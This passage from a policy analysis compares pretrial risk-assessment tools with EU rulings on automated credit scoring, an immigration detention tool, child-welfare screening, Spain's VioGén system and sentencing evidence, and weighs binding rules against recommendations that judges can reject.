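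The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The law allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In a case about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added in February 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

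### How far the comparisons reach

The immigration tool is the closest match to a pretrial one, because officials use it to predict flight and danger when deciding whether to detain someone. A local court could rewrite its grid much as ICE did, although the PSA's sponsors forbid changes to the nine factors and their points. But the decision-makers differ. An ICE supervisor works for the agency that made the arrest, and the immigration judge who may review the decision weeks later doesn't see the tool's result. A bail judge is independent, usually hears the case within days and can read the form marked "Release Not Recommended".

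The Laken Riley Act has the same main weakness as a charge-based exclusion, since it relies on an accusation that may never lead to a conviction. But only a court can set the Act aside in an individual case, by finding that it doesn't apply or is unconstitutional. The 18-year-old's two months in detention are therefore strong evidence of the dangers of a binding rule, but weaker evidence about printed advice that a judge can reject.

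Allegheny's screeners show that people can resist a wrong score if they have good information of their own. In the Twin Peaks case in San Francisco, the court also had the criminal record that would have revealed the missing jail sentence, but nobody caught the mistake. Judges often have only about five minutes for a hearing. Mistakes are also easier to discover in Allegheny. When a screener closes a case, the child stays at home and a later report may reveal the mistake, whereas a detained defendant has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

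A robbery exclusion ignores the score, so it resembles the legal duty to investigate certain allegations more than the county's score-based default. De-Arteaga and colleagues had to leave reports of those allegations out of their study because screeners had no choice about whether to investigate them. San Francisco's exclusion raises the same difficulty for researchers, since every robbery booking got the same recommendation.

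Officers using VioGén fear that someone they rated as low risk will be killed and the death will be in the news, a fear bail judges would recognise. Allowing officers only to raise the rating makes sense when a needless increase mostly takes up police time. In pretrial release, a needless increase can make a defendant lose a job or spend weeks in jail, so a rule that only allows increases needs much more justification. The VioGén questionnaire also assesses a particular threat to a particular victim, which the PSA doesn't do.

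The sentencing evidence supports one of the better arguments for fixed rules, which is that the result depends more on the judge without them. It also supports Lum and colleagues' warning about the power of whoever chooses the charge. But a sentence follows a conviction and is partly a punishment, so a judge can legitimately give a longer one for robbery than for theft even if both people pose the same risk. Before trial, the judge can't punish the defendant for the charge because it is unproven.

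Critics of pretrial tools can use the SCHUFA ruling to test whether an official's decision really differs from the score. By that standard, judges in the southeastern county, who followed 53 percent of recommendations, look very different from a bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score. The ruling has no force in American courts, and even in Europe the GDPR doesn't govern how police and prosecutors use data in criminal cases. A separate EU directive does, and it prohibits fully automated decisions that harm a person unless the law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.
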